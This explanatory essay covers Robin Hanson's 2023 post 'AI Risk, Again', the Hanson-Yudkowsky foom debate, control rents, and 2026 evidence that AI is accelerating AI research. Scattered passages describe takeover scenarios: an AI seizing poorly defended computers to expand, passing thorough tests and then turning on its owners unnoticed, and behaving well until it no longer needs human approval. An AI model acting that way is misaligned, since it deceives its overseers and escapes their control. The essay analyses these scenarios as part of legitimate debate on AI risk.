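# Robin Hanson's "AI Risk, Again" (2023) and the foom debate after ChatGPT

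## What did Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about before ChatGPT?

The economist Robin Hanson published "AI Risk, Again" on his blog, Overcoming Bias, on 3 March 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared. The post restates a position he had defended since 2008 against Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn at length about the dangers of superhuman AI. Yudkowsky thinks a single AI system could grow in a very short time from a minor project into something more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Both men call this "foom", and Hanson thinks it is very unlikely. They disagree about how innovation works at least as much as about computers.

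Hanson teaches at George Mason University and, according to the magazine Reason, worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993. Yudkowsky founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. In 2008 both men wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias, where they debated foom in a series of posts that November and December. They debated again in person for ninety minutes in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. In 2013 MIRI published the posts and a transcript of the live debate as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, an e-book of more than 700 pages credited to both men. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares the exchange's standing among transhumanists to that of the Lincoln-Douglas debates.

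Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement began before the blog existed, and neither changed his position much between 1998 and 2008. Hanson argued on a mailing list in September 1998 that if half a dozen big insights accounted for most progress in AI, someone could write them all on one page, and anyone who read it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He thought this was plainly false, so he concluded that many small insights must matter. Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Re: Singularity* that the central idea of general relativity fits in two sentences but still takes years to understand.

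Early in their 2008 debate, Hanson listed several points on which he and Yudkowsky agreed. Both thought machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk and would more likely than not arrive within a century. Both wanted some people working on how to make it "friendly". Hanson also expected a growth explosion. In his reading of history, the world economy passes through growth modes, long periods in which it doubles at a roughly steady rate. Rare jumps to a much faster mode came with the arrival of humans, then farming, then industry. He guessed that the next jump would cut the economy's doubling time to between a week and a month. He thought the most likely cause would be brain emulations, or "ems", which are computer models of particular human brains. Ems would behave as those people would, and anyone with the hardware could copy them. He estimated that they were two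 to six decades away.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that AI matters and could bring very fast change, but they disagreed about how widely the growth would be shared. Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up together, with many firms and machines sharing in the growth. Yudkowsky expected one project to pull far ahead of the rest. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and he took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%. Hanson said he approved of Yudkowsky's working on the problem, but he objected that if too many people overrated this one scenario, it would draw attention away from other important ones.

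### The case for foom

On 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky defined "fast" as weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and "foom" as an AI far smarter than anything else around, able to deliver in a short time technology that would take humans decades. He later wrote that his argument would still hold if foom took two years. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unprecedented.

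One of Yudkowsky's reasons was that he thought intelligence is mostly architecture, and that architecture is mostly a matter of deep insights. He and Hanson both distinguished a mind's architecture, the basic design by which it learns and thinks, from its content, meaning what it knows. Yudkowsky supported his view by comparing humans with chimpanzees. A human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, and no one has found a thousandfold difference in the genes that build it, yet humans have science and chimpanzees do not. He argued that if blind evolution could get so much from such a modest change, then improvements in mind design do not run into diminishing returns below the human level, and he saw no reason why diminishing returns should begin exactly at that level.

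Yudkowsky's other reason was recursive self-improvement, which he explained by analogy to a bond. If the owner spends the interest every year, the total received grows linearly, y = mt. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the growth rate is proportional to the amount already accumulated, dy/dt = my, and the total grows exponentially, y = e^(mt). In Yudkowsky's account, human history resembles reinvesting only part of the interest. Evolution produced brains, and people used their brains to develop science, but they have not yet used science to redesign the brain. An AI could apply its discoveries to its own design. For example, if its programmers asked it to invent a better method of storing and retrieving memories, and it used the old method itself, it could install the new one and be slightly better at solving the next problem.

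Self-improvement does not always continue. A compiler (a program that translates and speeds up other programs) can optimise its own code once, gain perhaps 50% in speed, and then gain nothing more. Yudkowsky compared the difference to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each neutron releases 0.9994 further neutrons on average but runs away if it releases 1.0006. He expected a self-improving AI either to stall or to run away, and thought a gradual climb at a pace humans could follow was unlikely. He also thought the gains would stay with the system that made them. In his view, a well-designed mind would need little outside data and could expand quickly by taking over the many poorly defended computers on the internet.

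Yudkowsky conceded that nobody could solve equations of this kind to describe a real self-improving AI. The mathematics gives a reason to expect a break with past trends, but no estimate of how strong the feedback would be. Hanson focused on that omission. He argued that anyone can derive infinite growth by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything else. In real economies, dozens of factors affect one another in loops, and the combined result is nearly always steady exponential growth. Hanson estimated that an AI would have to increase its capacity by more than twenty orders of magnitude to go from unimportant to ruling the world within about a week. Yudkowsky thought this figure misdescribed his view. He had in mind some years of work to reach a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI obtained nanotechnology, and more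 after that.

### The case against

Hanson began in 2008 with a parable about a company, UberTool, that plans to develop tools for improving tools and keep the best versions to itself until it can emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take for an investor to give this plan even a tiny chance. His closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools and led a team to do this. In 1968 the team showed the public the first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed. They had many of the key insights decades early, but they were not radically productive even at improving their own tools. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large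 community of builders and users.

More generally, this claim is about lumpiness, or how much progress comes from a few large innovations rather than many small ones. Hanson thought that nearly all innovation, including innovation in minds, is less lumpy than people imagine. He compared minds to cities, which work well when a great many details are right, so nobody expects a brilliant theory of city design to make one new city vastly better than all the rest.

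Hanson therefore argued that content should matter more than architecture, and he cited Douglas Lenat, whose 1980s program EURISKO revised its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky admired EURISKO as a self-improving system, but Lenat concluded from it that AI programs learned slowly because they knew so little. Lenat went on to build Cyc, a huge hand-entered store of common-sense knowledge. Yudkowsky had already dismissed Cyc as a failure in 1998, and Hanson granted in 2011 that it still did not learn fast. Lenat may have been right about why AI programs learned slowly and wrong about the solution, but Cyc was weak evidence for the importance of content.

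Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether one AI project could pull far ahead of its rivals. Hanson listed conditions that let the winner of a competition do so, including secrecy, a few crucial design choices, and independence from other firms' inputs. Where information leaks and competitors share standards, they copy the leader and the gap closes. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every other, but farming and industry spread their gains much more widely, which Hanson attributed to information leaking more easily. On this view, an AI that bought parts from many suppliers and sold to many customers would enrich them as it grew.

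Yudkowsky found the comparison of Engelbart's mouse with a self-improving AI "flabbergasting", because Engelbart's tools helped people with peripheral parts of their work and didn't change their brains. Häggström, a statistician, leaned towards Yudkowsky in the review *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013), but thought the objection was good and put numbers on it. If writing takes up 2% of research time, a better word processor can save at most 2%, and the self-improvement loop soon fizzles out. If the AI's own thinking makes up 90%, the loop runs longer, but the other 10% should still become the bottleneck. Even infinitely fast thought would then make research only ten times faster, unless the AI also sped up laboratories, deliveries and other outside work. Häggström was not sure that Yudkowsky had answered this conclusively.

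### Two ways of arguing about the future

These disagreements reflected a deeper one about what counts as a good reason. Hanson wanted to rely on abstractions that a community of specialists had already tested on many cases. For the growth of broadly capable systems, he thought that meant using the economics of growth. In 2008 he gave a probability of a quarter to a half that the series of three past jumps in growth would not continue roughly as before, and in 2013 he called the jumps a useful but weak guide. Still, he argued that many dozens of factors had come and gone over the last few million years, while overall growth had suddenly and lastingly sped up only three times. An AI's ability to redesign itself would be one more factor, and he wanted to know why this one should be special.

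Yudkowsky objected that this meant extrapolating past a change in the causes. His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. The trend had held for decades while human engineers did the thinking, so it is weak evidence of what happens once minds running a million times faster do it. He argued that the best available way to predict something new is to picture the causes at work and draw only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where the evidence strongly favours one side. He complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side picks a favourite set of past events and refuses to consider any other.

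Häggström described Hanson's method as induction and Yudkowsky's as deduction. Hanson relied on three past growth jumps, and Häggström was unconvinced by forecasts drawn from so few data points. Yudkowsky's causal story had no record of successful predictions, which was what Hanson meant when he called its concepts "unvetted". Neither man was willing to accept the other's kind of evidence, so settling the debate required evidence that both would accept.

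### AlphaGo Zero and the citation test

In October 2017, Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero supported his side of the debate. The AI company DeepMind had built the program to learn the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. It used no human games or hand-made features, had a simpler design than earlier versions, and surpassed the best human players after three days of training. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that play had improved after DeepMind discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, the kind of content Hanson expected newcomers to struggle without. He also noted that a single laboratory had done this without assembling components from many suppliers, and that in about two years computer Go had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to being far beyond human reach, with no self-improvement involved. Yudkowsky added that he would have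 lost money betting against such speed, because progress had been more extreme than his own position. He acknowledged that Go is a closed game suited to self-play and that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI.

Hanson replied within days that this last admission concerned the central question, which was how fast one system could grow relative to everyone else across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. He argued that computer science has long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting and linear regression. AlphaGo Zero was a fine addition to them, but one more such tool was little evidence of whether a last tool would ever complete the set. Most useful software, he added, still consists of complicated combinations of simple tools, in which the details matter more than the architecture. He had made a related point after an earlier AlphaGo success.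 He compared a Go program to one firm's product, where a secret breakthrough can matter a lot, and argued that a general AI would need a range of skills more like a whole nation's, and that nations do not pull far ahead of others because of a single invention.

I̶t is a fair reply as far as it goes.

 

Hanson's argument explains why a Go program is weak evidence about general AI, but it also means that little short of a general AI could count against his view. Yudkowsky pressed this point in a podcast with Sam Harris, asking whether, if Hanson's theory is wrong, anyone would find out before the world ends.

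In March 2018 Hanson answered that one big advance should change our estimate of how lumpy AI research is no more than one big earthquake changes our estimate of how earthquakes vary in size, though two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence. He thought citations would be better evidence still, since larger advances attract more of them. Studies of science had found that citations follow nearly the same distribution in most fields, once one divides each paper's count by the average for its field and year. If machine learning were lumpier than other research, an unusually large share of its citations should go to a few papers. Hanson expected its distribution to differ little from that of other fields.

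However, citations may not measure lumpiness. Hanson himself suggested that researchers might cite an advance according to its rank within the field rather than its absolute size. A field with one giant discovery and a field with many middling ones would then produce identical curves. He thought this unlikely and wanted to see evidence for it, but if it were true, the curve would look the same across many fields, as it does. Readers of his blog raised other doubts. One was that companies may keep their most valuable work secret, to which Hanson replied that the excitement about machine learning rested on published results. One reader pointed to the atomic bomb, where many small improvements each added nothing to the explosive yield until, together, they took it from zero to 22 kilotons. If AI followed that pattern, it could advance suddenly even though every paper looked modest.

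In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that evidence other than citations could also change his view of intelligence, such as examples of big, lumpy innovations that made a large difference to a system's performance. He said he would give particular weight to proof of important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates.

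## What future did "AI Risk, Again" predict, and why did Hanson want to wait?

The first half of *AI Risk, Again* (2023) describes the future Hanson thought more likely than foom. He expected the whole economy to grow very fast, while people kept imperfect but adequate control over the machines driving that growth. He concluded that most work on controlling advanced AI should wait.

### An economy that doubles every few months

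Hanson predicted that sometime in the next few centuries, the world economy will probably enter a transition lasting roughly a decade. Afterwards it may double every few months or faster, instead of about every fifteen years as it does now. He thought AI was the most likely cause, either as ems or in some stranger form, and that another jump to even faster growth might follow within a year or two.

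An economy that doubles every fifteen years grows by about 4.7% a year (2^(1/15) ≈ 1.047), while one that doubles every three months is sixteen times as large after a year. The fifteen-year figure is a little fast for recent decades, though the difference is tiny next to a sixteenfold rise. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, put world output in 2019 at $74 trillion, twice the level of 2000, which implies growth of about 3.7% a year.

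The idea of growth modes comes from Hanson's paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (begun in 1998 and revised in 2000), which fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. Nobody measured output for most of that time, so Hanson mainly used figures that the economic historian Brad De Long had worked out from population estimates, on the reasoning that consumption per person was roughly constant until recently. One version of the model added together four exponential curves. The other used three and let them combine more flexibly.

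| Growth mode | When it began to dominate (four curves) | Doubling time (four curves) | Doubling time (three curves) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 2,000,000 BC | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed | 1730 | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 1903 | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The unnamed mode has no obvious historical meaning, and Hanson thought it was needed only because a simple sum of modes makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt. In the second version he combined an old mode x and a new mode y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). Setting a = 1 gives the simple sum, a larger a gives a sharper switch, and an a near zero gives a slow blend. The best-fitting a was 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which grew up alongside farming. Hanson preferred this version, although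 it implies that the industrial mode did not become the larger part of the economy until 2020.

Hanson projected the next mode by assuming that the next jump would resemble the earlier ones. In the second version, each new mode grew roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before. Dividing 6.3 years by those factors gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The first version gives a range of under three weeks to four years. The post's "every few months" is therefore slower than the forecast from the model Hanson preferred. He had a separate reason for that estimate. He told a blog reader that a factory typically takes a few months to produce as much value as it cost to build. If factories could build factories without human workers, he reasoned, their number could double in about that time.

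This gives a rough idea of what is physically plausible, but it omits a lot. A factory buys materials and parts, so not all the value it produces is available for building the next one. The reader also objected that AI might improve mostly through better algorithms, which need no new factories. In that case, the doubling time of factories would be a poor guide to how fast AI capability doubles.

Hanson's expectation of a further jump after "a year or two" also fits the paper. Each earlier mode multiplied world output by a few hundred, which is about eight doublings. At three months per doubling, that takes two years.

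Häggström's complaint about too few data points applies here too, since the paper has only two jumps between one kind of economy and another. Hanson got a third by treating the growth of animal brains over 550 million years as an earlier mode, though he acknowledged that brain size is not directly comparable with economic output. *A note on historical economic growth*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, accepts Hanson's projection as a reasonable best guess but finds no very strong reason to expect growth modes to follow any particular pattern in their timing or speed. It also describes a rival reading of the same history, in which growth sped up continuously because more people had more ideas, which then supported more people. That reading also points to explosive growth this century. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* is more cautious and calls it unclear how much weight such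 trends deserve.

The timing of the next transition is less certain than its speed. Hanson checked the three-curve model by fitting it only to data from before 1900. It gave nearly the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but put the date at which industry would dominate at about 2060 instead of 2020. He also calculated when the next mode would arrive if industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming had, and got 1976 and 1996, both already past. His stated dates have also changed. In June 1998, he suggested a transition within about fifty years in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message to a mailing list (Hanson 1998). The 2000 revision of the paper called one likely within a century, and the abstract of the final version said only that the data ["weakly suggests"](Hanson's abstract) this.

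 By 2023 he was writing of "the next few centuries".

Some critics, like Yudkowsky before them, rejected the method itself. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply from March 2023, gives the example of asking whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would cause human extinction. People would answer by working out what the explosion does, not by pointing out that economic transitions have always taken longer than a few minutes. The critic saw no rule for when past growth rates should constrain a forecast. Hanson answered in the comments that the critic had offered no other basis for estimating such rates, only an appeal to uncertainty. That is a reasonable defence of using the trend for a first guess, though it doesn't make the guess precise.

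### Control rents

People would gain little from fast growth if the machines kept the proceeds. Hanson treated this as a version of the old problem of hiring someone whose work you can't fully watch. Economists call the employer the principal and the worker the agent. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson (2019) distinguished two ways the principal can lose. The agent may earn "agency rents", or payments beyond what the job requires, because the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does. The principal may also get less of what they wanted, even if the agent earns nothing extra.

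In the 2023 post, Hanson used the rents that leaders take as a rough measure of how hard organisations are to control. Leaders gain at the expense of owners, suppliers and customers, more so at nonprofits and publicly traded companies than at privately held ones. Political and military leaders take rents too, and sometimes seize a whole country in a coup. People who are culturally distant from the leaders, such as the poor, usually lose more to these rents.

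Hanson thought competition keeps these control rents tolerable, because people who get a bad deal from one organisation can often go to another. He also thought large organisations are already "super-intelligences" compared with any one person, and that people mostly keep them under control. In *Why Not Wait on AI Risk?*, Hanson (2022) gave the example of an AI that schedules rides for a taxi firm. If it stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI in charge of a whole firm or army could do much more damage before its owners cut off its supplies. But Hanson thought such coups were a familiar risk. In his view, one firm's loss of control rarely threatens others, and liability insurance could cover bystanders when it does.

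Hanson accepted that AIs might be harder to control than human managers, since people would be slower, less competent and culturally more distant from them. Even so, he thought people could tolerate control rents two or four times as high as today's. He did not derive those factors, but a hypothetical example shows why such rents could be tolerable. If managers now take 5% of the return on an organisation's capital and AI managers took 20%, the owners would still keep 80% of the return in an economy that grows sixteenfold a year, and they would become enormously rich.

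The same numbers look less reassuring for people's share of the economy. Suppose people own everything at the start, capital doubles every three months, and people and AIs reinvest all they receive. With rents at 20%, the economy doubles twenty times in five years, while human wealth doubles sixteen times. People are then about 65,000 times richer, but they own only a sixteenth of the total. With rents at 5%, they would still own half.

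Hanson and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had talked past each other on a similar point in 2019. Christiano had described a gradual loss of control, in which AIs pursue easily measured goals such as profit while people lose their influence over where society is going. Hanson took this to mean that agency rents would grow until people were worse off than before, and he objected that economists had found no such effect. Christiano did not think his scenario needed unusually high rents. AIs could earn ordinary rents, save them, and later use the influence they had bought. Hanson had himself mentioned that AIs might save and eventually control most capital, but he regarded that as a separate and well-known concern.

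Hanson's main evidence was that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational and still find modest rents. He compared people to a twelve-year-old king or queen who must hire adults to run the kingdom, and doubted that more capable advisers would leave the child worse off. Few of these models have a principal who is less capable than the agent, though Hanson has replied that those few don't show huge added rents. Most of the models also assume a legal system that enforces contracts, which is a bigger problem for his argument. The child monarch similarly depends on other adults to uphold the child's claim to the throne.

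People could lose everything even without a foom. Once machines did every job better and more cheaply, people would have no labour worth selling and would have to live on what they owned. Readers of Hanson's blog compared this with the fate of horses after the spread of cars. Unlike horses, people would own Hanson's future ventures, but that ownership would be worth something only while courts, police and armies upheld it, and AIs would probably do most of that work too. Competition could also work against the owners, because a venture that stopped paying them would have more to invest than rivals that kept paying. AIs that owned property might want to protect property in general, and that could be enough to save people's holdings. Hanson's comparison with today's firms does not show that it would be enough, because today both the owners and those who enforce their rights are human.

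### The case for waiting

Hanson thought people learn to control things mostly by working with actual examples. He argued that people in 1500 could have done little to learn how to control twentieth-century organisations and weapons. Since people now know so little about future AI systems, he thought they should mostly save their resources for later or improve control of the organisations they already have. He suggested decision markets, in which traders bet on what would follow from each option an organisation is considering.

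He had made similar arguments before. In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he imagined asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or invasions of privacy by the police. He thought it would have been "crazy" to build a research field so far ahead of any use for it. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* he added that money invested now would pay for far more analysis later. If money grows at the same 4.7% a year as the economy, a dollar becomes about a hundred dollars in a century but only $1.60 in ten years. The case for waiting is therefore strong if advanced AI is at least a century away, as Hanson told AI Impacts he expected, and weak if it is a decade away.

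Hanson did accept that people would have to prepare early if AI were to arrive all at once, at a moment nobody could predict. If the average wait were two centuries, for example, the chance of it arriving would be about one in 200 every year, which he thought was high enough to justify doing something now. But he expected progress to come in many smaller steps, which would give people warning. He also feared that too many early alarms would teach the public to ignore the later ones that mattered.

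*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* accepts that people in 1500 could not have planned for the twentieth century, but denies that the present situation is similar. The critic expected AI far more intelligent than any human team within a decade or two, and extinction if people could not control it by then. Nobody in 1500 faced such a deadline. Hanson rejected both predictions, so his analogy can't settle the disagreement. In making it, he mostly restates his view that the danger is distant and that mistakes will be survivable.

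A policy of fixing problems as they appear fails for mistakes that people can't survive. It could also fail more gradually, if people handed power to AIs that behaved well until they no longer needed human approval. It therefore matters a great deal whether ordinary testing would catch such AIs, and Hanson thought a decade-long transition gave enough time for that testing.

In the discussion under Hanson's piece, the critic mentioned that during the Manhattan Project, the physicist Richard Feynman warned that laboratories were storing too much uranium too close together. Waiting for an accident would have been a bad way to learn this. But Feynman was looking at real stores of uranium, the kind of concrete detail Hanson wanted people to wait for. The example therefore supports acting before the first disaster more than it supports working on the problem decades before anyone has built the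 system.

### Nuclear power and the cost of delay

Hanson also wanted to wait because he thought early fear could do lasting harm. He objected to the argument that even a tiny chance of extinction would justify a large delay in AI, because it assumes the same progress would still happen, only later. As an example, he said regulations inspired by nightmare scenarios had kept nuclear power from reaching most of its potential for seventy years. He said he had seen regulation mostly stop many other promising technologies, though he didn't name them, and he thought excessive fear was already slowing progress worldwide. He also thought slowing AI might require a dangerous degree of central control.

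Readers disputed the nuclear example. One argued that nuclear plants cost so much because large plants are difficult to build safely. Another replied that excessive regulation is what makes safe construction so expensive. Neither gave figures, nor did Hanson in the post. The example does show that a delay can become close to permanent, a real harm that advocates of a pause have to take into account. It doesn't show that this harm outweighs the risk, because that depends on how likely a catastrophe is. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that Hanson misdescribed his opponents on this point, since most of them put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% or more. A 5% chance is high enough that their concern doesn't depend on an argument from tiny probabilities. A decision to give up nuclear power can also be reversed later, unlike extinction.

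### The economy in late 2026

In late 2026, US output showed little sign of a new growth mode. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate the effect of data centre construction on the US economy. Spending on data centres and their equipment had reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, but Furman estimated that the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, mainly because the United States imports most of the equipment. Including the stock market boom that came with it raised the estimate to about 0.6%.

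Those estimates concern spending, while Hanson's forecast was about what the economy can produce. Furman left productivity gains from AI out of the calculation, describing the signs of them as "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that AI's effect on productivity growth appeared small so far and that most firms used it lightly or not at all.

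Small effects on GDP, however, are weak evidence about what comes next. In Hanson's growth paper, a new growth mode begins as a small, fast-growing part of the economy and is almost invisible in the total until shortly before it takes over. In his example, the transition first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by only 6% of its previous level, so that growth of 4.7% would become about 5%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Hanson also noted that many things grow faster than the economy for a while, but nearly all of them slow down once the size of the economy limits them. It is not yet possible to tell from Furman's figures or the Federal Reserve economists' whether AI will start a new growth mode or slow down as most things do.

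## Why did Hanson still think foom unlikely, and what did he concede?

In the second half of the post, Hanson answered people who rejected his forecast because they expected foom. He described what foom would require, called it very far from anything we have experienced, and said he was disappointed that so many people thought it likely.

### What foom would require

Hanson describes a scenario in which one small AI venture stumbles on a single, extremely potent innovation and keeps its rivals from using it while it grows. The resulting system becomes far smarter than everyone else in nearly all important areas and extremely good at coordinating its own operations, which by then are enormous. Unlike most software, which is only a tool, it is a full agent with its own plans and goals. For this to end in disaster, the system must also pass thorough tests and then turn against its owners without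 anyone noticing in time to stop it.

Hanson described the system's final goals as "nearly maximally non-aligned", or at right angles to its owners' goals in a space of many dimensions. Two random directions in such a space are almost always close to a right angle. So he meant goals unrelated to ours, not hatred of humans, though such goals could still be fatal to us.

As a made-up example, suppose a project starts at one-millionth the size of the world economy. It would need about twenty doublings to match a world economy that isn't growing, since 2^20 is about a million. If the rest of the world is growing too, the gap closes only at the difference between the two growth rates.

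| Project doubles every | Rest of the world doubles every | Time for the project to catch up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | (no growth) | 5 years |
| 3 months | 6 months | 10 years |
| 3 months | 3 months | never |
| 1 week | (no growth) | 20 weeks |
| 1 week | 3 months | about 22 weeks |

Starting bigger helps less than one might expect, since a project a thousand times larger still needs ten doublings. Whether rivals can grow as fast matters most, so much depends on Hanson's condition that the venture keep its innovation to itself.

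A long list of conditions makes an outcome improbable only if the conditions are fairly independent. Six independent conditions with a 50% chance each would all hold about 1.6% of the time. If the first had a 50% chance and each of the others had a 90% chance once the earlier ones held, all six would hold about 30% of the time.

Several of Hanson's conditions seem likely to occur together. A system much smarter than people in most areas would probably also be better at keeping secrets and passing tests. A reader of his blog pointed out that speed would also help with secrecy. The reader thought the industrial revolution must have looked almost like a foom to farmers, but it moved slowly enough for people elsewhere to learn from it and build their own industries. An AI that doubled its abilities in minutes or hours would leave competitors no time to do that. The reader granted that if the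 doubling time were a few months, Hanson would win the argument.

Other conditions aren't made more likely in this way. Whether one innovation could be so potent depends on how lumpy progress is, not on how well a system could hide it. Coordination may also be partly separate from intelligence, since large organisations full of clever people still find it hard. The conditions are therefore less of an obstacle than their number suggests, but the first is still a big one.

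### What Hanson held to

Ten months earlier, in *Foom Update* (May 2022), Hanson had considered whether recent AI progress should change his mind. He noted that developers had got impressive performance on a wide range of tasks by combining fairly simple architectures with enormous datasets. But the new systems had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement", and their makers had kept the systems' values simple and separate from everything else. The best system was also not much better than the second or third best. Hanson called all of this weak evidence, because he thought AI with broader and greater abilities than people was still a long way off.

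In 2023 he said much the same about chatbots. He thought they were especially unlike the systems people feared, which would improve themselves, have very broad abilities and hide their intentions, so he found it an odd time to complain that a new AI system might have killed everyone. He also recalled that impressive demonstrations had set off bursts of anxiety about automation roughly every three decades since at least the 1930s, and that each time people had wrongly feared machines would soon take all the jobs. This history is a reason to distrust public alarm, but it is weak evidence about foom because there have been only a few such bursts and they mostly concerned unemployment.

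On 7 March 2023, four days after publishing the post, Hanson added a paragraph about systems that predict the next word. Some people had argued that with enough data and hardware, such systems would match or exceed human performance, and that if they could also predict actions, they would cover many kinds of behaviour. Hanson replied that this would not be enough for foom, because even to attempt it, a system would need to be very good at designing and testing alternative architectures, and it might still fail.

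### What he granted

Hanson accepted that foom is logically possible and that nothing we know rules it out. He objected to the high probability that others gave it. He also told a reader that he wasn't claiming there are "natural ceilings" on ability, so his case doesn't depend on AI stalling near the human level.

Hanson granted that the human, farming and industrial revolutions each probably came from a single underlying innovation. This is awkward for his view that progress comes mostly from many small steps. He answered that these were the three biggest innovations in human history, and that large parts of the relevant world grew together each time. That fits farming and industry fairly well, but it fits the arrival of humans less well, since chimpanzees didn't share in the growth.

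Hanson made two more concessions, both about AI itself. In 2023 he accepted that AIs might be harder to control than human managers, though he expected this to be tolerable. In *Foom Update* he had already accepted that the new systems suggested "a substantial influence of architecture" on performance. But he added that this influence was not obviously greater than in most earlier AI systems, so he did not take it as evidence that one brilliant design would outrun all the rest. These concessions did not change his view of foom, which he had called very unlikely, but never impossible, since 2008.

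### Has AI begun to improve itself?

One reader of the 2023 post thought recursive self-improvement was fundamentally different from past innovations. If each improvement made the next one come faster, the first system to improve itself could foom just by being first. Hanson answered that all past economic growth had come from "recursive self-improvement of the world economy", which the reader called a fair and underappreciated point. Hanson's answer shows that feedback alone needn't put one project ahead of everyone else, but it doesn't cover the case where most of the feedback takes place inside one company.

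A reader of *Foom Update* had suggested something in between, a "human-assisted" foom in which better AI tools make it easier for people to build better AI. By 2026, companies were seeing something like the first stage of this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that each of its engineers was producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, with AI writing much of it. The company cautions that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

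More direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results: Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

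A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers' own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasoned that algorithmic progress must have sped up by perhaps two to three times, because better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power for training. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, research output grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have increased by about four to nine times. Cotra raised this to roughly ten because new ideas get harder to find as research advances. Anthropic staff had informally reported a figure of about twelve.

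This calculation's weak point is its assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, computing power may account for about two-thirds of research input. If so, labour would have to grow eight to twenty-seven times (the cube of two to three) to produce the same acceleration.

The same number affects whether self-improvement can keep accelerating without more hardware, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If better software supplies the extra input, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. The growth rates in that analysis imply an r of about 1 if labour and computing power grow together. But better AI supplies more labour, not more chips. If labour makes up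 a third of the input, only a third of the feedback remains and r falls to about 0.3. The authors proposed experiments to check assumptions like these, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets.

This is a more precise version of the bottleneck Häggström described in 2013. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls it one of the strongest objections to such an explosion. But in another 2025 Forethought analysis, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden thought the explosion would probably be substantial once AI had fully automated AI research. They gave about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in under one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten.

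Davidson (2026) argued in *Updates from METR report* that METR's findings ruled out the strictest version of the bottleneck objection, which holds that extra labour should make little difference unless computing power also grows faster. Progress had roughly doubled without faster growth in computing power. Davidson still thought that computing power could become a bottleneck later, and called an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". Progress could also be slowed because some algorithms help only in very large training runs, which better software alone can't provide. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) expected this to have only a small effect, given how companies probably measure their progress.

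In November 2026, OpenAI published separate evidence, a record of its models' pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before it receives further training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year.

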